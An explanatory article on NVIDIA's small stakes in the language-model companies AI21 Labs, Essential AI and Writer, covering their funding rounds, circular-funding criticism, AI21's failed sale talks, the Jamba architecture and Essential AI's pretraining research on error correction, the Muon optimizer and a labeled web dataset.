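# NVIDIA and three early language-model companies: AI21 Labs, Essential AI and Writer

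## Why a chipmaker buys small stakes in model companies

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI models. Since 2023 it has also been one of the most active investors in companies that use those chips. Its early investments in language models, which learn to predict text and can therefore write it, included AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells models to businesses, and Essential AI, a San Francisco startup. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar founded Essential AI in 2023. At Google, they had helped create the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. Lists of NVIDIA's holdings often also include Writer, which builds models for large corporations, but the evidence for that stake is weak.

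NVIDIA bought small stakes in AI21 and Essential AI in funding rounds that also included rival chipmakers. Neither startup disclosed how much NVIDIA invested.

### How a minority stake works

A private company usually raises money by selling new shares in rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. One investor, or a few together, leads the round. The lead examines the company, negotiates the share price and usually invests the most. Other investors then participate, which means they buy shares at that price. A minority stake is a share of the company too small to control it.

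Essential AI raised its Series A this way in December 2023. The venture capital firm March Capital led the round, and its managing partner, Jamie Montgomery, sits on Essential AI's board. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and three financial investors also participated, and the company mentioned no board seat for any of them. Participants in such rounds typically receive preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before the founders if the company is sold. They may also negotiate the right to see regular accounts or invest in later rounds. They do not get enough votes to replace the chief executive or decide whose chips the company uses.

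The valuation a company announces with a funding round is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. AI21 raised $155 million in August 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion (AI21 Labs, 2023). If that valuation includes the new money, as announced figures usually do, the investors in the round together got about 11% of the company, and someone who put in $10 million got about 0.7%. By November, AI21 had raised $336 million in total, less than a quarter of its valuation. A few investors had agreed on a price for a small part of the company, which is much weaker evidence of what a buyer would pay for the whole than an offer for all of it would have been, as AI21's later sale talks would show.

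### The rounds, and whose name is on them

AI21 reopened its Series C that autumn and announced in November that Intel Capital and Comcast Ventures had brought the total to $208 million, at the same valuation (AI21, 2023). A year later, Writer announced $200 million from a group with three co-leads, two of which each placed a partner on its board (WRITER, 2024).

| Company | Announced | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Did the company name NVIDIA? |
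|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | August 2023 | Series C | $155 million | $1.4 billion | None identified | Yes, as "NVIDIA" |
| AI21 Labs | November 2023 | Series C, extended | $208 million in total | $1.4 billion | None identified | No, only "previously announced investors" |
| Essential AI | December 2023 | Series A | $56.5 million | Not given | March Capital | Yes, as "NVIDIA" |
| Writer | November 2024 | Series C | $200 million | $1.9 billion | Premji Invest, Radical Ventures, ICONIQ Growth | No |

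NVIDIA invests through two separate teams, so the investor's exact name matters. *How NVIDIA Fuels the AI Revolution With Investments in Game Changers*, a 2023 company blog post by Archibald, describes both. Vishal Bhagwati's corporate development team makes direct investments, which are meant to produce joint work and strengthen NVIDIA's platform. Its holdings then included the language-model companies Cohere and Inflection. NVentures, the venture capital arm under Sid Siddeek, also wants its companies to use NVIDIA's technology, but explicitly aims for "strong financial returns". Its 19 investments at the time leaned towards drug discovery, manufacturing and other specific industries.

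AI21 and Essential AI both named NVIDIA as an investor and didn't mention NVentures, which suggests that NVIDIA invested directly. Press releases can blur the distinction between a company and its investment arm, but AI21 listed Samsung's arm, Samsung Next, by name in the same sentence as NVIDIA, which suggests that it was paying attention to the difference.

A third NVIDIA programme, Inception, adds to the confusion about which companies are "backed by NVIDIA". It is free to join and gives startups technical and marketing help, but membership does not make NVIDIA a shareholder. By Archibald's count, it had more than 17,000 members in 2023.

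### What each side gets

NVIDIA's simplest motive is demand for its chips. A model company needs GPUs to train its models and more GPUs to run them for as long as it has customers. Whether the company buys the GPUs or rents them from a cloud provider, NVIDIA benefits if it made them. One more small customer hardly matters to a company of NVIDIA's size, but a large number of model companies might, because some of the biggest GPU buyers, such as Google, design their own chips and could shift work to those.

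NVIDIA may also learn from the companies it invests in. Chip design takes years, so NVIDIA has to guess early what kinds of computation developers will want, and Vaswani and Parmar are the sort of people worth asking. Archibald writes that the investments "augment our R&D" in software, systems and semiconductors. NVIDIA's engineers talk to customers whether or not it owns shares in them, but a shareholder probably gets franker answers.

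Software is another reason to invest. Developers who write their programs around NVIDIA's libraries have to redo part of that work if they move to another maker's chips. NVIDIA is open about wanting its portfolio companies to build on its technology. Its *NVentures* page describes the investment arm's current offer, which includes access to NVIDIA's technical teams and help building NVIDIA technologies into products.

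Any investor can supply money, but NVIDIA can also give a model company other kinds of help. Archibald lists engineering help with training and running models, introductions through NVIDIA's sales force, and advice on growth. AI21's August announcement also quoted Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, praising the team's "innovative work", an endorsement that a startup can keep using when it sells to cautious corporate buyers. A founder in 2023, when NVIDIA's best chips were scarce, might also have hoped for earlier deliveries, though neither AI21 nor Essential AI announced any such promise.

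These small stakes give NVIDIA limited influence. Google, which makes its own AI chips, joined both 2023 rounds alongside NVIDIA. AMD, NVIDIA's closest competitor in GPUs, joined Essential AI's round, and Intel's venture arm joined AI21's extension. Each investor could hope to win the company's computing business but could not insist on it. Essential AI, for example, later used AMD and Google chips.

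### What training costs

How far a round of this size goes depends on what the company wants to train. A standard approximation gives the amount of arithmetic in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of words that developers cut text into. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count toward this total.

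By the formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what NVIDIA's H100 could manage in practice in 2023, would need about 580,000 hours, so a thousand of them would need a little over three weeks. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the bill is about $1.75 million, which any of the three companies could have paid. But because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, ten times as many of each would raise the bill a hundredfold to $175 million, more than AI21 raised in August 2023 and about three times Essential AI's Series A. That covers one successful run, but not failed runs, smaller experiments, data or salaries.

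Frontier developers, those who build the most capable models of their time, kept raising both numbers. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. The trend may not have held exactly since then. If it did, costs grew nearly fourteenfold in three years, and a sum that paid for a whole frontier run in late 2023 would have paid for about 7% of one in late 2026.

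This growth hurts only a company that tries to keep up. Better chips and methods also make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, so a startup can choose to stay behind the frontier and sell something smaller. But $200 million isn't enough to match the largest laboratories year after year.

### Does the money just come back?

If a model company spends so much of its budget on computing, some of the money NVIDIA invests in it is likely to return to NVIDIA. Critics call this circular funding. NVIDIA buys shares, the startup spends part of the money on GPUs or on a cloud service that runs them, and NVIDIA records the purchase as revenue. Outsiders see what looks like independent demand, but NVIDIA has partly paid for it. If NVIDIA stopped investing, it would lose some of its sales too.

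The arrangement is also cheap for the chipmaker. Suppose NVIDIA invests $100 and the startup spends $50 of it on NVIDIA's chips. At the gross margin of about 75% that NVIDIA reported for the autumn of 2026, it keeps some $37 of that $50 after the cost of making the chips, and it still has the shares. (The sum is only right if the startup would not have bought the chips otherwise.)

Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026) reports critics' warnings that the spending could repeat the risks of the dot-com years. In the late 1990s, several telecoms equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products and took heavy losses when those customers failed. A startup doesn't have to repay an equity investment as it would a loan, though the investor can still lose its stake. Both arrangements raise the concern that a supplier is inflating demand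 for its own products by funding its customers.

NVIDIA's case for its investments, as Archibald presents it, is that these companies already rely on its technology and capital helps them grow. On this view, the demand comes before the investment. This is plausible for a model company in 2023, which would have needed GPUs whoever its shareholders were. It doesn't fully answer the objection that investment creates demand, because a startup with more money can buy more chips.

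NVIDIA could not have gained much revenue from chip orders funded by its investments in these three companies. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $53 million an hour. The three rounds, with AI21's extension, total $464.5 million. Even if NVIDIA had supplied all of that money, including Writer's round, and all of it had come back as chip orders, the orders would have equaled about nine hours of revenue.

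That comparison is a little unfair, since NVIDIA was far smaller at the time of the first two rounds. Its revenue was about $18.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2023. If NVIDIA had supplied all the money in the AI21 and Essential AI rounds, its investment would have equalled about 32 hours of revenue, or 1.5% of that quarter's total. But it was one of many participants, and the companies spent the money over years and partly on staff. Circular funding through these companies can't have made a visible difference to NVIDIA's sales.

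The objection is stronger against NVIDIA's investments as a whole. Struta (2024), writing for S&P Global, counted 38 funding rounds that NVIDIA joined in 2023, nearly four times as many as the year before. Invezz, using PitchBook data, gives 54 for 2024 and nearly 67 for 2025, and puts the total up to February 2026 at roughly $53 billion over about 170 deals. That is close to half of NVIDIA's revenue in its latest quarter, though spread over a much longer time. The average is about $310 million a deal, more than AI21's entire Series C, and the recipients include OpenAI and the cloud company Nebius, which need far more chips than AI21 does.

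Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* relays reports from November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has opened an early-stage inquiry into NVIDIA's accounting. The Wall Street Journal could not establish the inquiry's precise focus, so it does not yet provide evidence about the startup investments either way.

### An investor that also competes

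By late 2026 NVIDIA supplied and held shares in companies like these, and it also made its own language models, the Nemotron family. It releases them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, for AI agents that do coding and office work over many steps. AI21 and Writer had been seeking business customers for years, and Essential AI originally planned to automate tedious office workflows.

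NVIDIA has an advantage over startups that sell access to their models. They have to recover the cost of training from their customers, while NVIDIA can give a model away and earn its money on the chips that run it. Nemotron can also help a small company by sparing it the cost of pretraining, and NVentures offers to help its portfolio companies build Nemotron into their products. This offer is awkward for a company that sells its own model, because accepting it removes one reason to train that model.

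NVIDIA has also agreed to buy outright a company in which it held a small stake. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models, and Archibald's 2023 post lists it among NVIDIA's direct investments. On 3 September 2026, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* an agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 28 times the three rounds combined. The site has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to shares for employees who stay. In early December the deal had not closed, and NVIDIA planned to complete it in the first half of 2027.

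Buying a company raises questions that a minority stake does not, because an owner can decide which models a website displays and which chips it supports. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and chips from every maker, and that nobody would need NVIDIA's hardware to use it. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control over a key channel for distributing AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarised in October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. If the deal is completed, one company will make the chips that a small developer of open-weight models may train on, publish free models that compete with the developer's, and own the site where most of the developer's users would look for its models.

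## AI21 Labs: from its own language models to a failed sale

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Shashua had already co-founded Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought for more than $15 billion. Shoham is an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford and a former principal scientist at Google, and Goshen had co-founded a network analytics company. Their first product was Wordtune, a writing assistant that suggests ways to reword sentences, released in October 2020 according to Contrary Research.

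AI21 trained its own models from the start. LabIndex's *AI21 Labs* lists Jurassic-1, from 2021, at 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. Jurassic-2 followed in 2023 and powered Wordtune and AI21 Studio, a platform where developers paid to build the model into their own software. By November 2023, AI21 was also selling smaller models for single jobs, such as summarizing a text or answering questions from a company's documents. It argued that buyers of general-purpose models pay for abilities they never use. One of the two customers it named for the question-answering model was One Zero, a digital bank that Shashua controls.

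The investors in the August 2023 round included Google, NVIDIA, Samsung Next, Walden Catalyst, Pitango, SCB10X, b2venture and Shashua. The round valued the company at $1.4 billion, more than double its previous valuation of $664 million, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua*. The money was for growth and for models that could reason across many subjects. AI21 Labs quoted Shashua as expecting an impact "of a global scale and quite soon". The company had about 260 employees and planned to hire 100 more in 2024.

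### How Jamba saves memory

AI21's most original technical work was Jamba, a family of open-weight models that it began releasing in March 2024. Business customers often want a model to read long contracts or financial filings, but an ordinary Transformer needs a lot of memory for long texts because its attention layers store data for every token.

An attention layer lets the model use earlier words when it processes a new one. For every token, the layer computes a key and a value, which are two lists of numbers. The model compares later tokens with the key to judge how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information it then draws on. Any later token might need them, so the model keeps all the keys and values in GPU memory. The size of this store, the key-value cache, is:

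bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are separate comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. Mixtral, a conventional open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, has 32 attention layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, one user's text of 262,144 tokens (usually written as 256K) would need a cache of 32 gigabytes.

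Jamba also has 32 layers, but only one in eight uses attention. With 4 attention layers of the same dimensions, the cache shrinks to 4 gigabytes. The other 28 are Mamba layers, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in late 2023. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary, called a state, and updates it with each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, Bₜ controls how much of the new token enters the state, and Cₜ controls what the layer reads out of it. All three depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep a name in the state and gradually drop filler words. The state is the same size after ten tokens as after 200,000. In Jamba, the states of all 28 Mamba layers together take up roughly ten megabytes.

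The drawback is that a fixed-size state has to compress the text and loses details. *Jamba* (2024), which introduced the design, compared small versions with and without attention. The pure Mamba model often answered in the wrong form. Shown examples of film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative", it might label the next one "Very Good". The mixed model did not have this problem. One attention layer in eight worked about as well as one in four, so AI21 chose one in eight, which takes less computation.

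Jamba also reduces computation with a technique called mixture of experts. In every second layer, 16 alternative sets of parameters (the experts) replace the usual single set, and a small router picks two of them for each token. Jamba uses only 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters for each token, but the GPU still has to hold all 52 billion in memory because the next token may go to different experts.

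| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention layers | Cache at 256K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 13 billion | 32 of 32 | 32 GB |
| Jamba | 52 billion | 12 billion | 4 of 32 | 4 GB |
| Jamba-1.5-Large | 398 billion | 94 billion | 9 of 72 | 9 GB |

The first Jamba fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Jamba-1.5-Large, from August 2024, needs eight such GPUs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its 398 billion parameters would fill 796 gigabytes, more than the 640 available. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) introduces a compression method that lets the model process a full 256K tokens on one eight-GPU machine. The release also fully supported Hebrew and Arabic, a first for AI21 according to Calcalist's *AI21 unveils upgraded long-context Jamba models for enterprises*.

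NVIDIA has since used the approach in its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model, which combines Mamba-2 layers, expert layers and a few attention layers. NVIDIA also distributed Jamba 1.6 through its software for businesses. This commercial tie was separate from its shareholding in AI21, and AI21 advertised it to cautious customers. But memory savings matter most to companies that run models on their own machines. Customers who pay by the token mainly notice price and quality, and on those AI21 was competing with much larger laboratories.

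### The round that never closed

In April 2025 AI21 stopped developing Wordtune and concentrated on business customers. Senior researchers and executives were starting to leave for new startups around the same time. AI21's main hope was now Maestro, a system it had launched that year for running AI agents.

In May 2025, AI21 was raising a $300 million Series D with backing from Google and NVIDIA, according to the dated headlines on Calcalist's *AI21 Labs* page. That was nearly as much as it had raised in its first eight years. For the rest of 2025, people widely treated the round as finished. On 1 January 2026, Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* stated that AI21 had neither completed nor formally announced the round, and that the company's capital structure did not include it. AI21's last completed fundraising was still the November 2023 extension.

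AI21 said the delays arose because investment talks had turned into acquisition talks. This is believable, since an investor that might soon buy the whole company has little reason to settle the price of a small stake first. But the delays left AI21 without new money for more than two years while its competitors raised a great deal.

AI21 raised $336 million, but some accounts give a higher total because they include a $300 million round that never closed. *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of Employees* (Orbach, 2026), published in Hebrew on the news site Ynet on 7 July 2026, gave $636 million, the sum of the two. On the same day, an English article by Orbach in Calcalist, *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*, put the total at about $336 million. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*, from December 2025, probably included the unclosed round as well, since it mentions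 an investment in May 2025. Two weeks later, Globes had revised its figure to "no more than $336 million".

### Talks with NVIDIA, then with Nebius

At the end of December 2025, Calcalist reported that NVIDIA was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion. AI21 had about 200 employees by then, so the price worked out to $10 million to $15 million each. Calcalist thought NVIDIA wanted the researchers more than any product. Globes heard that AI21 was asking for over $2 billion and that the other parties expected to pay much less.

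AI21's statements about these talks are hard to reconcile. Goshen told employees in an email that AI21 and NVIDIA had both denied the report of a deal, but that AI21 was in talks with several parties, "including Nvidia". In early January, Shashua told Bloomberg that there were such talks but "nothing even close to talking about it in the press", according to Calcalist's *"There are talks with Nvidia and others"*. AI21 then announced that it had "not held discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition".

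Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* suggests that the denial depends on the word "acquisition". Large technology companies had begun to hire a startup's staff and license its technology without buying the company itself, as Google did with Character.AI and NVIDIA did with the chip designer Groq. Such a deal can avoid a long wait for regulators' approval, and it would let AI21 say truthfully that nobody had discussed an acquisition. Shashua and Goshen both confirmed some kind of talks with NVIDIA, so the denial can hardly mean that there were none. What NVIDIA wanted to buy remains unclear, and the $2–3 billion figure comes only from press estimates.

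The talks with NVIDIA failed, and in April 2026 The Information reported that AI21 was negotiating instead with Nebius, a Dutch cloud company founded by former executives of the Russian search company Yandex. Nebius has a large development center in Tel Aviv and had bought another Israeli startup, Tavily, for up to $400 million earlier in the year. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* described AI21 as a way to add language models to the same platform for agents. Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* reported that Nebius had a market value of $32 billion and that NVIDIA had said it would invest $2 billion in the company. NVIDIA would therefore have been an investor in both the buyer and the seller.

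### What remained in May 2026

On 18 May AI21 told its staff that the Nebius negotiations had ended and that it would cut its workforce from about 180 to 70. It stopped developing Jamba and selling standalone models, which left Maestro as its only active product line. Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* quotes its reason for dropping the models, that they were "not a sufficient source of income on their own".

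Anyone who builds an AI agent must decide which model handles each step, which tools the agent can use, how often it should check its work and when it should give up. With five models to choose from at each of four steps, there are 625 combinations before any choice of tools or checks. According to Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua's AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*, AI21's Maestro learns to predict what each configuration will cost and how likely it is to succeed, then runs simulations to find the best one.

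As a hypothetical example of the savings, suppose a cheap model completes 80% of tasks at 2 cents each, and an expensive one completes those and another 15% at 30 cents each. Sending everything to the expensive model costs 30 cents a task. If the agent tries the cheap model first and calls the expensive one only after a failure, the average cost is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 cents, and it still completes 95% of the tasks. This works only if the agent can detect the cheap model's failures. Otherwise, wrong answers go to the customer, which is presumably why AI21 emphasizes Maestro's ability to check and correct its own output.

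Such a system can use other companies' models instead of AI21's. When AI21 (2025) made Maestro available inside customers' private networks on Amazon's cloud, it advertised Maestro's connection to the leading models Amazon offers there. Maestro is more useful when it can choose freely among other companies' models, but a customer who lets it choose has no special reason to pay for Jamba.

Accounts differ on what Nebius paid for. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team, much of which would move to its Tel Aviv offices. That would make the deal an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to obtain a company's staff, at less than a twentieth of the lowest price reported for the NVIDIA talks. AI21 acknowledged that it had discussed an investment or a sale, but said the final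 agreement was a purely commercial one under which Nebius would build Maestro into its cloud services. AI Engineer's *AI21 Labs*, a company profile from August, calls the deal a technology licensing partnership and reports that both companies denied it was a sale or acquihire.

The two accounts may describe some of the same money. AI21 said it had signed Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with several customers, including Nebius, and a payment for software can also buy access to the people who wrote it. Calcalist's account is specific about the sum and the offices, but its sources are anonymous. Nebius did not absorb AI21, which in November was still recruiting under its own name and selling a new service. Some engineers may well have moved, but the evidence that the whole team did is weak.

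### Why AI21 fell behind

Calcalist estimates AI21's revenue at roughly $50 million a year, hardly changed since 2023. Mistral AI had reached an annual rate of about $400 million by May 2026 and Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells to businesses, about $200 million. Those two figures are run rates, which project a recent period over a full year and so make a growing company's revenue look higher, but the gap is still large.

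The usual explanation is cost. Globes reported in December 2025 that AI21 had realized it could not stay independent in an industry where processors and data centers cost billions of dollars a year. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* describes how a contest over algorithms became one over computing power, chips and distribution. With frontier training costs more than doubling each year, $336 million could not have kept AI21 level with OpenAI. Assuming each of 200 employees cost $200,000 a year, payroll alone would have taken $40 million, most of the company's revenue, before any spending on training.

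But Cohere could not match OpenAI's spending either, and it still grew. It had raised more than $2 billion, about six times as much as AI21, and had about four times the revenue. By that crude measure, AI21 got more revenue from each dollar it raised, but it did worse on growth, which persuades investors to put in more. Cohere was valued at $7 billion and Mistral at $14 billion, each about 35 times its annual revenue rate. Potential buyers had good reason to hesitate at a price of $2–3 billion for AI21, which would have been 40 to 60 times its revenue, for a business that had not grown in over two years.

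Calcalist also blames a lack of focus. AI21 ran a consumer app, Wordtune, alongside its business products and kept a relatively expensive organization ready for a breakthrough that never came. The timing fits this explanation fairly well, because AI21's few hundred people were dividing their attention between Wordtune and the Jurassic models in 2023, when corporate buyers were choosing their first suppliers. But growth did not return after AI21 dropped Wordtune in 2025, so the lack of focus was at most an early mistake that the company corrected too late.

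The small home market is a weaker explanation, because AI21 was never confined to it. Its 2023 customers included Carrefour, eBay and Ubisoft. Cohere and Mistral do not come from the largest market either. Mistral, however, could pitch itself to European governments and companies as a local alternative to American suppliers, while AI21 had no local market of that size in Israel.

AI21 attributed some of its trouble raising money to the war in Israel. When Calcalist interviewed Shoham for *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* in April 2026, the offices were almost empty because of missile fire from Iran, and a missile had hit the building next door during an earlier war. Yet AI21 completed its last round in November 2023, weeks after the fighting in Gaza began, and other Israeli technology companies raised billions of dollars in 2025. Shashua's other AI startup,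 AAI, which he co-founded in late 2023, also raised hundreds of millions at a valuation above $1 billion. Pitango, an investor in AI21, joined that round, but investors did not put another $300 million into AI21.

### After Shashua

In July 2026 Shashua told AI21 he intended to leave the company and its board. He was focusing on AAI, now called doubleAI, which develops tools that write and speed up software. Industry sources told Globes that he had never run AI21 day to day and that some people there had barely noticed his presence, so his departure probably affected the company's reputation more than its work. By late November AI21's *Our Mission* listed Goshen as sole chief executive and Shoham as chairman.

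The two remaining founders gave Globes an interview that month. In *"We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour"*, Gilad (2026) counts four changes of business focus and mentions a new product that NVIDIA has embraced. The product is most likely the service on AI21's *LAB-AS-A-SERVICE MODEL TRAINING* page, which the company was promoting by the end of November. AI21's researchers work with a customer to build tests from the customer's real tasks, then train a specialized model on the customer's data. They tune the model together with the software that runs the agent, and the customer owns the result.

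AI21 says training raised the score of Emet, a payroll assistant from the company Deel, by 20.7 points, to 8 points above the best general models, but it does not name the test or the models. This is post-training, which adjusts an existing model and usually needs far less computing than pretraining a new one. AI21 no longer has to pay for a new general model every year. Each customer that trains its own model needs GPUs, which would be reason enough for NVIDIA to like the approach.

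## Essential AI: from office automation to open models

Essential AI set out in 2023 to sell office software. Two years later it was doing research on pretraining and giving the results away, roughly the reverse of AI21, which gave up its own models to concentrate on products.

Essential AI's founders, Vaswani and Parmar, belonged to the eight-person Google team that introduced the Transformer in June 2017 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time, which made poor use of GPUs. The Transformer compares all the words of a training text at once, so developers could train much larger models on much more text.

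After Google, the two co-founded Adept, a startup that wanted AI to operate any piece of software. They had left by 2023, before Adept ran into trouble. According to *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era* by rokosbas, Adept raised more than $415 million, some of it from NVIDIA, and then lost its remaining co-founders and most of its team to Amazon. Adept said it would have had to spend much of its time raising money to keep training its own models, and Essential AI started with only about a sixth of what Adept had raised.

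### The Enterprise Brain

Thrive Capital led Essential AI's seed round of $8.3 million, and Jamie Montgomery of March Capital also invested as an individual. AMD, Google and NVIDIA joined the Series A in December 2023, which brought its total funding to nearly $65 million.

Essential AI promised products, under the name "Enterprise Brain", that would learn a company's slow, repetitive work and take it over. In Bloomberg Law's *Essential AI Comes Out of Stealth With $57 Million in Funding* (2023), Vaswani said that work such as data analysis is "harder than it should be". VentureBeat found more specific aims on the company's website: to make data analysts ten times faster, let other employees answer questions from company data without an analyst, and let financial analysts cover more companies. Nothing was on sale yet, and VentureBeat noted that many startups were already competing for the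 same customers.

Essential AI says it went back to basics in February 2025 because research and product development were competing with each other. A product team would need engineers to fix customer complaints quickly, while pretraining research would need the same people and chips for months of experiments that might fail. The company had $65 million, which was hardly enough to staff both properly.

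Parmar had already left. Stackforce's career profile *Niki Parmar* dates her job at Anthropic from January 2025, and Fortune (2025) named her that June among the researchers who had moved there. Losing one of its two founders may have contributed to Essential AI's change of plan, though the company attributed the change to the conflict between research and product. According to the profile, Parmar now leads work on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. This stage of training comes after the one Essential AI chose to focus on.

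### Catching errors before reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that would stop partway through a solution, identify a mistake and start again. DeepSeek attributed this behavior to reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI's first paper after the change, tested whether the behavior begins during pre-training, before reinforcement learning.

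The researchers took problems with correct step-by-step solutions and had a strong model insert a small error into each solution, such as a wrong sum, that led to a wrong answer. They gave the model under test the problem and the corrupted solution, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. A model that only continues the text will repeat the wrong answer. They tested 40 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, from OLMo-2, an open model family with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. None of the checkpoints had been through reinforcement learning.

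Six datasets covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, giving 240 pairs of dataset and checkpoint. In 231 of them, the model recovered from at least one planted error. This is an easy test to pass, since one of the datasets has 9,070 problems. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing used for pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76.

A second experiment used the models' own mistakes instead of planted ones. Only 154 of the 240 pairs showed any correction, and the six correlations between accuracy and computing average about 0.36. The test was harsh because it kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, which left as few as 41 questions in one case. But a reasoning model has to catch its own errors in practice, and there is much less evidence that these models can do that than that they can catch planted errors.

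The paper also examines what the word "Wait," does. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy followed a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of answers in which the model openly points out an error, a is its accuracy after the stronger prompt "Wait, I made a mistake", and b is its accuracy without any prompt, counting only answers that do not mention an error. If e is 50%, a is 60% and b is 20%, the model gets 40% right. More pretraining raised e, so the models became more likely to detect errors.

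The researchers counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error. This inflates the results somewhat, because a model could reach the correct answer by ignoring the bad solution and starting afresh. But most of the gains came from answers that did mention the error, except in the general-knowledge questions, so some ability to correct errors does appear before reinforcement learning. The paper leaves open how much reinforcement learning then adds.

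### A more efficient optimizer

Pretraining repeats one step hundreds of thousands of times. The model predicts a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient, the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. For years nearly everyone used an optimizer called AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares AdamW with Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024.

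AdamW sets the step for each parameter separately. Muon exploits the fact that most of a Transformer's parameters sit in large matrices. The gradient G of a matrix can be written as a combination of independent patterns of change, each with a strength:

G = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe the patterns, and Σ holds the strengths. Usually a few patterns are far stronger than the rest. Muon discards the strengths and keeps the patterns:

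O = UVᵀ

W_new = W − η(0.2√n × O + λW)

W is the matrix of parameters, η sets the size of the step, and λ shrinks the parameters slightly so they don't grow too large. The factor 0.2√n, where n is the length of the matrix's longer side, makes the step about as big as AdamW's. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, a plain gradient step moves 100 times as far along the first as along the second. Muon moves about equally far along both, so the model also learns from the weaker pattern. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a quick approximation that leaves the strengths between 0.7 and 1.3. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

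Essential AI was mainly interested in large batches. Larger batches let a developer spread training over more chips and finish sooner, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from each token, which wastes some of the extra computing. The researchers trained models of 500 million parameters with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips, and ran further comparisons on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same error, and its advantage held or grew as batch size increased.

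The second half of the paper is about settings such as η, which developers find by trial and error. Trying 64 combinations on the 3.7-billion-parameter model would have taken nearly 820,000 chip-hours. The researchers instead tried a wide range of settings on a tiny model, then doubled its width and searched a smaller range around the best result. They repeated the doubling and narrowing until few combinations were left to try on the full-size model.

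A saving of 10–15% is modest, and the companies that spend the most on training benefit the most. On a $1 billion run, it would come to $100–150 million. Essential AI published the method, so the largest laboratories could use it too, and a better optimizer therefore lowers a small company's costs without bringing the company closer to the frontier.

### Labeling 24 trillion tokens

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers who want only the pages about mathematics, for example, usually train a program to recognize them, run it over the archive, inspect the results and start again, which can take months. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI labeled the pages once so that others could skip that work. The dataset holds 23.6 billion documents with 24 trillion tokens. Each document has labels in 12 categories, including subject, page type,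 depth of reasoning, assumed education level and technical correctness. A user can write a short database query for chemistry pages with advanced reasoning and no advertisements, for instance, and download the matches.

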